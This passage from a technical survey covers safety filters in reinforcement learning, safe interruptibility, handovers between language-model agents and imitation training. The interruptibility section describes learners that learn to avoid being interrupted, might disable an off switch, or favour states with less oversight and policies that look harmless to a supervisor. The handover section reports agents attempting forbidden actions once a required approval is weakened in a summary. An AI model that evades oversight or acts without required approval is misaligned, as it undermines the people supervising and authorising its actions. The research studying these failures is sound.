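- a filter, recording the proposed action
- a filter, recording the proposed action, with a penalty whenever the filter intervened
- a filter, recording the executed action

Ten agents were trained for each combination, differing only in their random numbers, and every final policy was tested 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. An agent depended on the filter if its performance dropped sharply when the filter was off.

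Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter but give no overall rate. For PPO agents trained with a filter, the table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in successful docking, first with the filter on and then with it off.

| Filter | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit simplex | 85 → 83 | 88 → 89 | 60 → 55 | 94 → 93 |
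| Explicit minimal-change | 96 → 23 | 93 → 80 | 68 → 54 | 89 → 89 |
| Implicit simplex | 92 → 34 | 73 → 46 | 50 → 44 | 89 → 92 |
| Implicit minimal-change | 96 → 19 | 95 → 77 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |

Removing the filter lowered the success rate by more than 10 percentage points in six of the eight two-dimensional cases but in only one of the eight three-dimensional ones. The penalty reduced the large drops but did not eliminate them. The explicit simplex filter caused the least dependence. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to its late interventions, which leave the agent more room to explore.

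This ranking of filters is less certain than the largest drops. The study also trained four groups of two-dimensional agents with neither a filter nor a penalty. These groups should have differed only by chance, yet their success rates without a filter ranged from 20 to 47 percent.

The success rates also don't measure unsafe behaviour. Agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty still docked in 83 percent of two-dimensional runs without the filter, but they broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with both the filter and the penalty broke one in about 1 of 703 steps. The missing penalty explains more of this than the filter does, because agents trained with neither broke a limit in about half of their steps.

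Recording the executed action worked worst for PPO. PPO agents trained this way docked in at most 3 percent of runs, even with the filter on. On the pendulum task, they lasted the full 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the filter's frequent interventions, which they say limited exploration. Another likely cause is that PPO treats the recorded actions as its own policy's choices, even when the filter chose them.

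The researchers also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC agents rarely docked in either condition, so their success rate had little room to fall. Overall, agents trained with a penalty but no filter were consistently among the best. Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter with a penalty where unsafe exploration is unacceptable.

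### Removing or adding a filter after training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the change in both directions. They trained PPO policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Some policies trained without a filter. The others trained with one, started every run from a safe state and received the penalty when the filter corrected them. The table shows the average total reward, out of a possible 250.

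| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, $w=0.1$ | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, $w=1$ | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, $w=10$ | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, $w=100$ | 202 | 202 |

The policy that performed best with the filter lost 85 percent of its reward without it. A stronger penalty prevented this loss on average, but all of the policies still broke the safety limits once the filter was gone. The policies that trained without a filter lost 10 percent of their reward when the researchers added one.

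On a real drone flying with the filter, a policy trained with the filter and a penalty weight of $w=1$ earned 316 out of 375, while one trained with neither earned 264. Part of that gap may come from the penalty, because a policy trained without the filter but penalized for breaking the limits earned 312.

### What the separation theorem proves

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering during training need not limit how well an agent can perform, provided the filter stays in place. Results like those above have contributed to a view that filtering does limit performance.

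Their proof concerns the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. This is the recoverable region of the best possible fallback. A *perfect* filter replaces every action that could take the system out of this set and leaves all other actions unchanged. The theorem assumes that:

- a perfect filter exists and never changes
- every training run starts inside the safe set
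- the system's responses and the rewards follow the same rules throughout
- rewards are bounded

Under these assumptions, and some technical ones, training never leaves the safe set. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, if its other conditions still hold. A policy that is nearly optimal with the filter is also nearly as good as the best policy that never fails, as long as it runs through the same filter.

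The proof of the last part compares two equations. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows. The best achievable value with the filter satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Bigl[r\bigl(s,\phi(s,a)\bigr)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so choosing the best proposal gives the same result as choosing the best safe action. The optimal value with the filter therefore satisfies the same Bellman equation as the value of the best safe policy. Because the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal. A policy that runs through the same filter after training executes the same actions, so it achieves that value too.

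Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, using learned filters because no exact one was available. Training with either of two filters earned at least as much reward as training without one. The filter that simulated its fallback before accepting an action allowed no safety violations in five training runs per task, while the one that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some.

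They did not test the policies without the filter, and the theorem does not cover that case. With the filter on, the car from the earlier example does equally well whether it proposes accelerating by 1, 2, 5 or 10, so an optimal policy may propose any of them. Without the filter, only accelerating by 1 is safe. A different filter could also turn the same proposals into worse actions. The theorem also does not limit how long training takes or guarantee that a neural network will find an optimal policy.

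The theorem is compatible with the evidence of dependence because the theorem concerns the policy and filter together, while the evidence concerns the policy alone. Filters can still harm learning in practice, as PPO's failure with executed actions shows, and a filter may be far from perfect. In three-dimensional docking, the implicit minimal-change filter intervened at practically every step. Agents trained with a penalty instead of the filter docked in 80 percent of runs without it and in 3 percent once it was switched on, so the filter blocked the task regardless of what the agents had learned.

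Two robotics papers from 2026 keep the safety filter in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* says it is critical to use the same filter during and after training, because the policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* also lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions, but its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so the formal guarantee does not extend to the finished system.

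### Why some learners ignore interruptions

A person who interrupts a learning robot changes the data it learns from, much as a filter does. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes whenever it could. In other settings, a learner might disable its off switch.

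They call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not stop it from learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on a single term in its update. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, two standard algorithms move $Q(s,a)$ towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}}).$$

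Q-learning, which is off-policy, assumes that the best available action comes next. Sarsa, which is on-policy, uses the action that actually came next, even if an interruption caused it.

A two-state example, adapted from Orseau and Armstrong, shows the effect. Inside, a robot can stay and sort boxes for a reward of 0.9, or go outside for a reward of 1. Outside, it can carry a box in for a reward of 1, but half the time a supervisor makes it return empty-handed for a reward of 0. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.5$.

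With Q-learning, each interruption lowers only the value of returning empty-handed, because that is the action the robot executed. The value of carrying a box stays the same, and the target for going outside uses that higher value. The values for the two choices inside settle at

$$Q(\text{go out})=1+0.5\times2=2,\qquad Q(\text{sort})=0.9+0.5\times2=1.9,$$

so the robot keeps going outside. With Sarsa, the target for going outside averages over what really happens there. Once the robot sorts boxes all the time, being inside is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$, and going outside once is worth

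$$1+0.5\,\bigl[0.5\,(1+0.5\times1.8)+0.5\,(0+0.5\times1.8)\bigr]=1.7.$$

The robot therefore stays inside. It would also learn to stay inside if it had started by always going outside, because that policy would be worth 1.67 and switching to sorting once would be worth 1.73. Given the interruptions, Sarsa earns 1.8 by staying inside, while Q-learning earns only 1.67 by going outside because it acts as if the supervisor were not there.

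Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if there are finitely many states and the robot keeps trying every action in each one. The supervisor must therefore leave some chance of not interrupting, though this chance may slowly shrink to zero. If the supervisor always interrupted, the robot would never carry a box in and could not learn the value of doing so. The proof does not apply to a safety filter because the filter blocks the same unsafe action every time.

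*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to overrides of any kind. It adds one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. Because this function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

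In this model, methods that search for the policy with the most reward take overrides fully into account. They can favour policies that steer towards states with less oversight, or that look harmless to the supervisor. The equations behind Q-learning have the same solution with or without overrides. Whether Sarsa accounts for overrides depends on which next action its target uses. If it uses the action that the policy would have chosen, Sarsa also ignores the overrides, and the warehouse robot would go outside.

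Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so Langlois and Everitt warn that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy does not predict how a learner will respond to overrides. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. A robot that damages its own motor, like one that is overridden, executes different actions from those it chose, and a learner that ignores such changes will not learn to avoid the damage.

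Which kind of learner is better depends on whether the supervisor or filter stays in place after training. If it will be removed, a policy that ignored it is better, provided the data showed what unsafe actions lead to. If it will stay, a policy that adapted to it should earn more reward, as the drone did.

### Training with a filter and running without one

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, wanted to use a safety filter only during training. Their filter coordinates a team of robots, and for 20 robots its calculation takes a third of the time available for each step. In simulation, three robots crossed an arena with four obstacles to reach goals on the opposite side. With the new method, no robot collided during training. The researchers then removed the filter and ran 300 episodes with each type of policy.

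Policies trained with SAC collided in 98.3 percent of the episodes, even though every robot reached its goal. Although SAC is off-policy, it could still overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter had corrected their consequences. Implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only actions that appear in the data, reduced the collision rate to 8.0 percent when the system recorded the executed actions. With 16 robots, however, policies from both methods collided in every episode because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions.

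To supply these missing states, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial ones in which robots move towards nearby robots or obstacles. They calculated what the filter would do in each state and trained the policy to copy it. This resembles DAgger with the filter as the expert, but no robot has to enter a dangerous state.

With the artificial states added, no robots collided under either method in the 300 episodes with three robots, though the true collision rate could be as high as about 1 percent. With 16 robots, the collision rates fell to 7 percent for implicit Q-learning and 13 percent for SAC. Adding these states therefore made more difference than the choice of algorithm.

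The researchers also prove a limit on how far such a policy can go wrong. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from its safety margin. The filter allows $h$ to shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha h$. If the policy alone exceeds this rate by at most $\nu$, a robot that starts outside the margin can never intrude into it by more than

$$\frac{\nu}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=2$ per second and $\nu=0.1$ metres per second, the limit is 5 centimetres, however long the robot runs. Errors do not build up as they can in imitation learning, because the rule pushes the robot back out of the margin.

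This limit applies to robots that can change speed instantly. The robots in the tests above had inertia, so the researchers relied on experiments for them. Their bound on the collision probability also holds only if the training states cover the states that the robots meet without the filter. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small real drones and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

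## When one language model continues another's work

A language-model agent reads the whole record of the run before every step. If another model wrote part of that record, the agent starts from a state it would not have produced itself, even when the files are in order and the record is accurate. This differs from a robot policy that receives only the current camera images, because those images don't show whether the policy or a person moved the arm into place.

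### Why the author of the history matters

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the state of an agent before step $t$ as

$$s_t=(x,\,a_1,\,o_1,\,\dots,\,a_{t-1},\,o_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the task, each $a$ is what the model wrote at one step, including its reasoning and commands, and each $o$ is the output returned. The model chooses its next action from $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, so its input includes its own earlier text as well as the test results.

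Suppose two agents have made the same edit to a program and seen the same test fail. The first agent's history contains a search that narrowed the fault to a date calculation, while the second's contains three attempts to trace it to the file's encoding and a plan for a fourth. The files and the test result are identical, but a model that continues the second history is more likely to try the encoding again. It may also pick up habits from the agent that wrote that history, such as editing files without reading them first.

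This kind of shift can be harmless. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) cut off one model's mathematical reasoning partway and had another model finish it. The combined solutions were often as accurate as before, and sometimes more accurate. These handovers may work well because a partial solution contains everything the next model needs, and the next model can check each line. In a harder test, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted misleading reasoning into a model's text to see whether the model would return to its original correct reasoning, and inserted helpful reasoning to see whether the model could build on it. Across 15 models with downloadable weights, good scores on standard benchmarks did not account for how well the models handled these insertions.

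### Changing the model for one reply

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues measured what happens when only the last reply in a conversation comes from a different model (*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, 2026). They tested all 72 ordered pairings of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score is the word overlap between its last answer and the correct one. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements, such as a keyword or a length, and the conversation counts as a success only if the model meets all of them.

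If model A writes the early replies and model B the last one, the effect of the switch is the average difference over the same conversations,

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\text{score}(A\to B)-\text{score}(B\to B).$$

The largest gain on Multi-IF was 13 percentage points, by GPT-5 nano, a small model, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two replies. The largest loss was about 8 points, by Claude Haiku 4.5 when it followed GPT-5 nano. On CoQA the effects stayed within about 4 points. DeepSeek V3.2 lost the most, again after GPT-5 nano, although the passage with the answers was in its context the whole time. Khraishi and colleagues think that models sometimes stay consistent with earlier answers instead of checking them against the passage.

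The effect was statistically significant in 16 of the 72 pairings on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, where chance alone would produce about four. To see whether it depended on the particular pair, the researchers fitted

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mu+\alpha_A+\beta_B+\varepsilon_{AB}.$$

The constant $\mu$ is the average effect. The *prefix influence* $\alpha_A$ measures how much A's history helps or harms whichever model comes next, and the *suffix susceptibility* $\beta_B$ measures how B responds to other models' histories in general. The remainder $\varepsilon_{AB}$ is specific to the pair or due to chance. This decomposition explained 70 percent of the variation on CoQA and 74 percent on Multi-IF, so a developer could predict much of the effect of an untested pairing from how each model behaves with others. Those predictions may not carry over to a new task, since the correlation between the two benchmarks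 was about 0.6 for prefix influence but only about 0.2 for suffix susceptibility.

A high susceptibility score also doesn't prove that a model is good at continuing other models' work. GPT-5 nano had the highest score on Multi-IF, probably in part because its own early replies were poor and almost any replacement helped. The Multi-IF results therefore combine the benefit of better early work with the effect of reading an unfamiliar history.

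### Handing over a half-finished programming task

Errors have little room to build up in a single reply. Runs were much longer in the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, where removing the history helped a stronger receiver and harmed a weaker one. Their agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, and automated tests checked whether each fix worked. The experiment paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

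The researchers switched models at seven points. They set these at the 5th, 10th, 15th, 25th, 35th, 45th and 50th percentiles of the number of steps the first model took when working alone, with separate values for easy, medium and hard tasks. If the first model finished before the switch, no handover took place, so the comparison includes only tasks that reached the switch under every condition. Besides the edited files, the second model received one of four things:

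- the first model's full history
- a summary written by the first model
- a summary that the second model wrote itself after reading the full history
- no history, only a note that a previous agent had worked on the task

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points. The solo rates differ between directions because different tasks lasted until the switch.

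| | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
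| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Opus solved 79.2 percent of the tasks alone but only 69.2 percent when it continued Haiku's run with the full history. With only the edited files it solved 72.4 percent, so removing the history recovered about a third of the loss. The rest of the loss probably came from Haiku's edits, which Opus had to build on or undo. In the GPT pair, the continuing model solved 83.7 percent alone, 67.5 percent with the full history and 79.7 percent without it, so removing the history recovered three quarters of the loss. The gain from removing the history is unlikely to be chance in either pair. Its 95 percent interval is 1.3 to 5.0 points for the Claude pair and 9.2 to 15.4 points for the GPT pair.

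In the opposite direction, Haiku scored about 5 points lower without the history, and Luna about 6. They also took 1.6 and 2.0 times as many steps after the handover as they did with a summary by the first model, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had established.

The stronger model fell further below its solo rate when it took over later. With the full history, Opus averaged 7 points below its solo rate at the three earliest switch points and 12 points below at the four latest. For Sol, the gap grew from 11 to 20 points. This pattern fits both explanations of the loss, because a later switch leaves more of the other model's text to read and more of its edits to deal with.

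To test whether the receiver was treating the history as its own work, Ganz and colleagues told the receiver in the Claude pair that a different model had done the preceding work. This made little difference, raising Opus's success rate only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent.

Having Opus continue Haiku's work with the full history was also expensive, at 1.61 dollars per task on average compared with 0.72 for Opus alone, mainly because Opus had to process Haiku's long record at every step. Abandoning Haiku's work at the switch point and starting again with Opus would have cost 0.90 dollars, including the abandoned work, and solved more tasks. For the GPT pair, continuing with the full history cost less than using Sol alone (0.36 against 0.47 dollars) but solved far fewer tasks.

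A weaker model's history did much less harm in two other kinds of task. When users revealed their requirements one at a time, the stronger Claude model closed 86 percent of the gap between the two solo scores. The last requirement always came after the switch, so the stronger model was the first to see the complete task. In a web-search benchmark, the stronger GPT model closed 96 percent of the gap. A search history is mostly evidence, which stays useful whichever model found it, while a programming history also contains guesses and half-finished repairs. Ganz and colleagues tested only the full history in these settings, so a shorter record might have worked even better.

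The main experiment used one benchmark and ran each task once per condition. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, and the size of these effects may differ for those models.

### The same asymmetry in other models

A later experiment with mostly different models found a similar asymmetry. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paired a small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, with three stronger ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The model taking over either had the full history in its context or got a log file it could search. When a stronger model took over, the log file gave better results in 10 of 12 comparisons and equal results in one. When Qwen took over from Kimi or GLM, having the history in context gave better results in seven of eight comparisons and equal results in the other. Results were mixed when Qwen took over from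 Sol. The researchers suspect this is because Sol's full reasoning is hidden from users, so its history contains less for the next model to use.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, Kimi solved 73.5 percent of the tasks when it worked alone. When it took over from Qwen three quarters of the way through a run, it solved only 37.2 percent with the history in context and 50.4 percent with the log file.

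In the other direction, Qwen could finish work that it could not have done alone. It solved 29.2 percent of the DeepSWE tasks by itself. When Kimi did the first 45 percent of its usual number of steps and Qwen the rest, they solved 72.6 percent, almost as many as Kimi alone, at less than half the cost. (The researchers counted Qwen as free because it can run on local hardware.)

The handover has to come at the right moment, however. In one task, the agent had to fit peaks to measurements from a spectrometer. When Qwen took over after 30 percent of Sol's run, Sol had not worked out what the horizontal axis meant, and Qwen fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates. When Qwen took over after 45 percent, Sol had found and checked the conversion, and Qwen completed the task. In general, Qwen did well once there was a working draft, a test had produced useful feedback and the remaining problem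 was narrow.

The stronger models were bad at recognizing when to hand over. When a prompt described these signs and told them to hand over once they saw them, Kimi never did, GLM did in 6 of 113 tasks, and Sol did in all 113. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a separate small model to watch the run and decide. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, it lowered costs by 65.9 percent on average. Accuracy improved or fell by less than 5 percent of its original value in 12 of the 22 cases, and fell by at least 5 percent in the other 10.

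They also compared this single handover with an existing system that chooses a model again at every step. With Kimi and Qwen on DeepSWE, the step-by-step system solved 66.4 percent of tasks at $4.37 each, and the single handover solved 72.6 percent at $1.28. This is rare evidence about repeated alternation between language models, and it suggests that switching less is better. But the two systems also differ in how they decide which model to use, so the number of switches may not explain the results.

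### Why two studies seem to disagree about histories

A history from another model can do a lot of harm, but KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, found large benefits from passing it on. They produced 181 unfinished runs by interrupting a Qwen model on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Three successors then continued each run with the files alone, the full history, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields for changed files, test results and remaining doubts.

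Passing on the history in any form reduced the median number of actions and tool results in the successor's run by 20 to 59 percent. When Qwen took over from another run of the same model, for example, the median was 99 with the files alone, 53 with a summary and 41 with the full history. The full history made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but the successor read 50 percent less text in total because it took fewer steps.

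The effect on success was smaller. The full history raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1, 6.6 and 14.9 percentage points for the three successors. Summaries and notes produced a statistically clear gain for only one successor. In 61 of the 181 runs, the files already contained a working solution at the interruption, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 runs that needed finishing, successors solved 14 to 24 percent with the files alone and 24 to 28 percent with the best form of history.

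Much of the apparent conflict with Ganz and colleagues comes from the relative strength of the models. KC and Budathoki used three open-weight models of similar size (24 to 31 billion parameters), and one of the successors was the same model as the sender. In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models, working alone, solved 19 and 25 percentage points more tasks than the weaker models they took over from. When the weaker model was the receiver, the full history helped by about 5 points, close to the 6-point gains of two of KC and Budathoki's successors. The successor in their study that did worst with the files alone gained the most, 14.9 points.

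The studies also use different baselines. KC and Budathoki compared each history with the files alone, whereas Ganz and colleagues also compared it with a fresh start. A receiver can do better with a history than with the files alone and still do worse than if it had started over. Without a fresh-start condition, *Handoff Debt* can't show whether continuing was better than starting over.

Finally, one study emphasises effort and the other success, though their findings on effort largely agree. In the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, runs with the full history were about 30 percent shorter than runs with only the files in three of the four cases, and equally long in the fourth. But when Sol took over from Luna, it solved 67.5 percent of tasks in runs of 17 steps with the full history, and 79.7 percent in runs of 25 steps with only the files. The extra steps evidently helped, so a designer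 who measured only effort would choose the option that solved fewer tasks. A strong model that inherits a diagnosis may finish sooner because it doesn't question the diagnosis.

KC and Budathoki's prompts also presented the history as evidence to check, while Ganz and colleagues inserted it as if the receiver had written it. Naming the true author had only a small effect, which suggests that a label alone would not explain the difference. An explicit instruction to verify the history might have a larger effect, but neither study tested that separately.

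### What notes preserve and what receivers do with them

A summary is shorter than a full history, but someone has to decide what goes into it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats on 739 artificial tasks in which an agent had to respect earlier decisions and completed actions. One format, structured notes, listed the relevant facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. Two others, the recent transcript and a prose summary, had the same length limit as the notes, so that none of the three could do better just by containing more text.

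| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
| --- | --- |
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured notes | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, stated directly | 85.3% |

The gap between the last two rows shows that a complete record is not enough. GPT-5.4 often failed to work out from the full history what was currently true and what was left to do. Some receivers also ignored clear information. In a test with 19 tasks and six receivers, the structured notes recorded that the agent had already updated a customer's address, yet two of the 114 continuations updated it again.

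The advantage of structured notes over the recent transcript depends on how the results are scored. All six receivers did better with notes under the main scoring rules. When Li, Maeda and colleagues added a check that the reported order status was correct, five of the six did worse with notes, by 4 to 10 percentage points, although only one of these differences was statistically clear. KC and Budathoki likewise found no format that was best for every successor. Notes seem to be most useful for details from early in a run. In a separate set of programming tasks, notes preserved 93 percent of the relevant file locations the first agent came across, compared with 13 percent for the recent transcript.

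### How a requirement turns into a suggestion

A summary can mention a requirement but no longer present it as binding, as with the security review described only as "in progress". In one example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the handover describes a missing approval for sharing a document as a formality that should not delay the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the document without the approval.

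The study had models write handovers in various circumstances. It measured how often the blocking condition lost its force or disappeared, and how often the next agent then tried to do something forbidden.

| What happened to the condition | Weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The handover stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Several rounds of summarising shortened it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
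| The writer left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Earlier messages repeatedly called the action low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| The writer fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| A summary with fixed fields shortened it | 27.8% | 0% |

Leaving the approval to the next agent was the most dangerous practice, although repeated summarising damaged more handovers. An agent vaguely told to sort out the approval can take that as permission to continue, whereas an agent that reads nothing about an approval may still choose a harmless action for other reasons.

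The researchers then tried two remedies on the same 64 handovers, most of which no longer presented the condition as binding. Without a remedy, the next agent tried a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of runs. When they restored the four parts of the original condition (that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do meanwhile), the rate fell to zero. Leaving out the explicit instruction to stop raised it to 7.0 percent, while leaving out any one of the other parts did not change the agent's actions.

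The other remedy left the handover as it was and told the second agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, but the written record was still wrong. If the second agent passed that record to a third agent that had not been given the instruction, the danger would return. A test of only the second agent's actions would miss this problem.

These results are better evidence of which kinds of handover are risky than of how often requirements weaken in ordinary use, because the researchers created pressures such as deadlines and told the acting agent to treat the handover as authoritative and to let mere caveats pass. The results also support keeping binding conditions in a separate field that cannot be reworded in a summary.

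### Measuring the shift in language-model agents

Training can prepare the receiver for histories unlike its usual ones, as an alternative to giving it better notes. Most work on this kind of training studies a simpler case, in which a student model learns from a stronger expert's runs and then has to continue from its own, less expert history.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far the two kinds of history drift apart. They ran two students and the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on ten programming problems. A separate model turned the history at every step into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts received similar numbers. The researchers then summarised each model's histories at a given step by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes their spread, and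 compared student and expert with the Fréchet distance:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance is zero when both the means and the spreads are equal. It dipped slightly until about step 10, rose sharply until step 30 and then kept growing slowly, even though both students had trained on the expert's runs. This is the covariate shift expected in imitation learning.

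Each estimate of the spread came from only ten histories, very few for 4,096 dimensions. But the distance between different samples of the expert's own histories stayed low under the same method, so small samples alone don't explain the increase. The measure doesn't distinguish a harmless difference in wording from a wrong diagnosis, so it cannot show how much of the shift hurts the student.

### Letting an expert finish the student's runs

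To train on such histories, Lauffer and colleagues generated what they call *on-policy expert corrections*:

1. The student starts a task and works until a randomly chosen step between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over without being told that another model did the earlier work. The system only converts the history into the expert's usual format.
3. If the expert's solution passes the tests and the run contains no long repetitive loops, the system keeps the run.
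4. The student trains on the expert's steps, with its own earlier steps serving only as context.

With DAgger, the expert would give one action for each state the student reaches. Here the expert completes the task, so the tests can show whether its correction worked.

On SWE-bench Verified, the method's success rate was higher than that of ordinary imitation of the expert by a relative 14 percent for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13 percent for one with 32 billion. The larger student solved 39.0 percent of the 500 problems after training on 961 corrections and 961 ordinary expert runs, compared with 34.4 percent after training on 2,000 expert runs. Adding more expert runs to the mix raised the rate to 40.0 percent. The researchers found that mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

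Step 4 was essential for the larger student. When it also trained on its own part of each run, its success rate fell from 40.0 to 31.8 percent, barely above the 31.2 percent it had scored before this training. All of these runs had ended in a correct solution, so a correct solution did not mean that the student's earlier steps were worth copying. The smaller student showed no such loss. Removing the filter for repetitive loops lowered the larger student's success rate by 3.6 points, although the filter had rejected less than 4 percent of its runs.

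Lauffer and colleagues also report that the student learns more from later switches. The success rate was 31.0 percent for switches at steps 0–6, 32.4 percent at steps 7–15 and 32.6 percent at steps 16–30. The largest difference is eight problems out of 500, which is too small to confirm this.

### DAgger for language-model agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues applied DAgger to these agents, with a stronger model as the teacher. The teacher acts with probability $\beta$ at each step, and $\beta$ falls towards zero as training proceeds. The teacher's early involvement matters because a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, and the teacher would then mostly be labelling hopeless runs.

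The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter programming model. The table shows the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved alone after training.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the methods below | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
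| Student acts alone, teacher scores every word | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Teacher and student mixed at every step | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Having the student start and the teacher finish, which resembles expert corrections, was the second-best method for both students. Mixing the student and teacher at every step solved another 12 or 13 tasks. The difference is modest but in the same direction for both student sizes.

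To check whether the gain came from better coverage of the student's own states, the researchers measured

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_e(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\right],$$

the average disagreement between the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_e$ about what to write next, over histories that the student produced alone. It is zero if they always assign the same probabilities. Under ordinary imitation it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose again to 0.126 as training continued. With either method of mixing, it stayed near 0.10. Continued imitation of the teacher's runs evidently made the smaller student worse at following the teacher in the states it reached by itself, and mixing prevented this.

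The two ways of mixing prepare a student for different handovers. If the expert always finishes the run, the student never gets control back in the training data. When the student and teacher alternate at every step, the student also acts after the teacher's steps and learns what the teacher would do there, so its training includes something like a handback. These states become rarer as $\beta$ falls. The final tests had each student work alone, so they didn't measure how well it would resume after a teacher's turn or cope with a history from a model it had never trained with. *VH-GPO* tests resuming after a teacher's turn directly during training.

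## When a person takes over from a software agent and returns it

A person who takes over from an agent usually looks at the web page or the files and skips most of the written history, which a language model taking over from another model can read. The person's clicks and edits leave no explanation for the agent to read. After the handback, each side may know only part of what the other did.

### One takeover and handback

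Suppose an agent is ordering twelve office chairs from a supplier's website. The chairs must cost at most 200 dollars each and arrive by Friday. After the agent fills the basket, the person watching notices that the chairs have no armrests. The person pauses the agent, swaps the chairs in the basket for another model and lets the agent resume.

| Step | What the person may not know | What the agent may not know |
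| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Whether the agent's last click has already taken effect | Why the person stopped it |
| Inspect | Which chairs the agent ruled out, and why | Which parts of its work the person checked and accepted |
| Act | Whether the new chairs still meet the delivery date | That the basket has changed, and who changed it |
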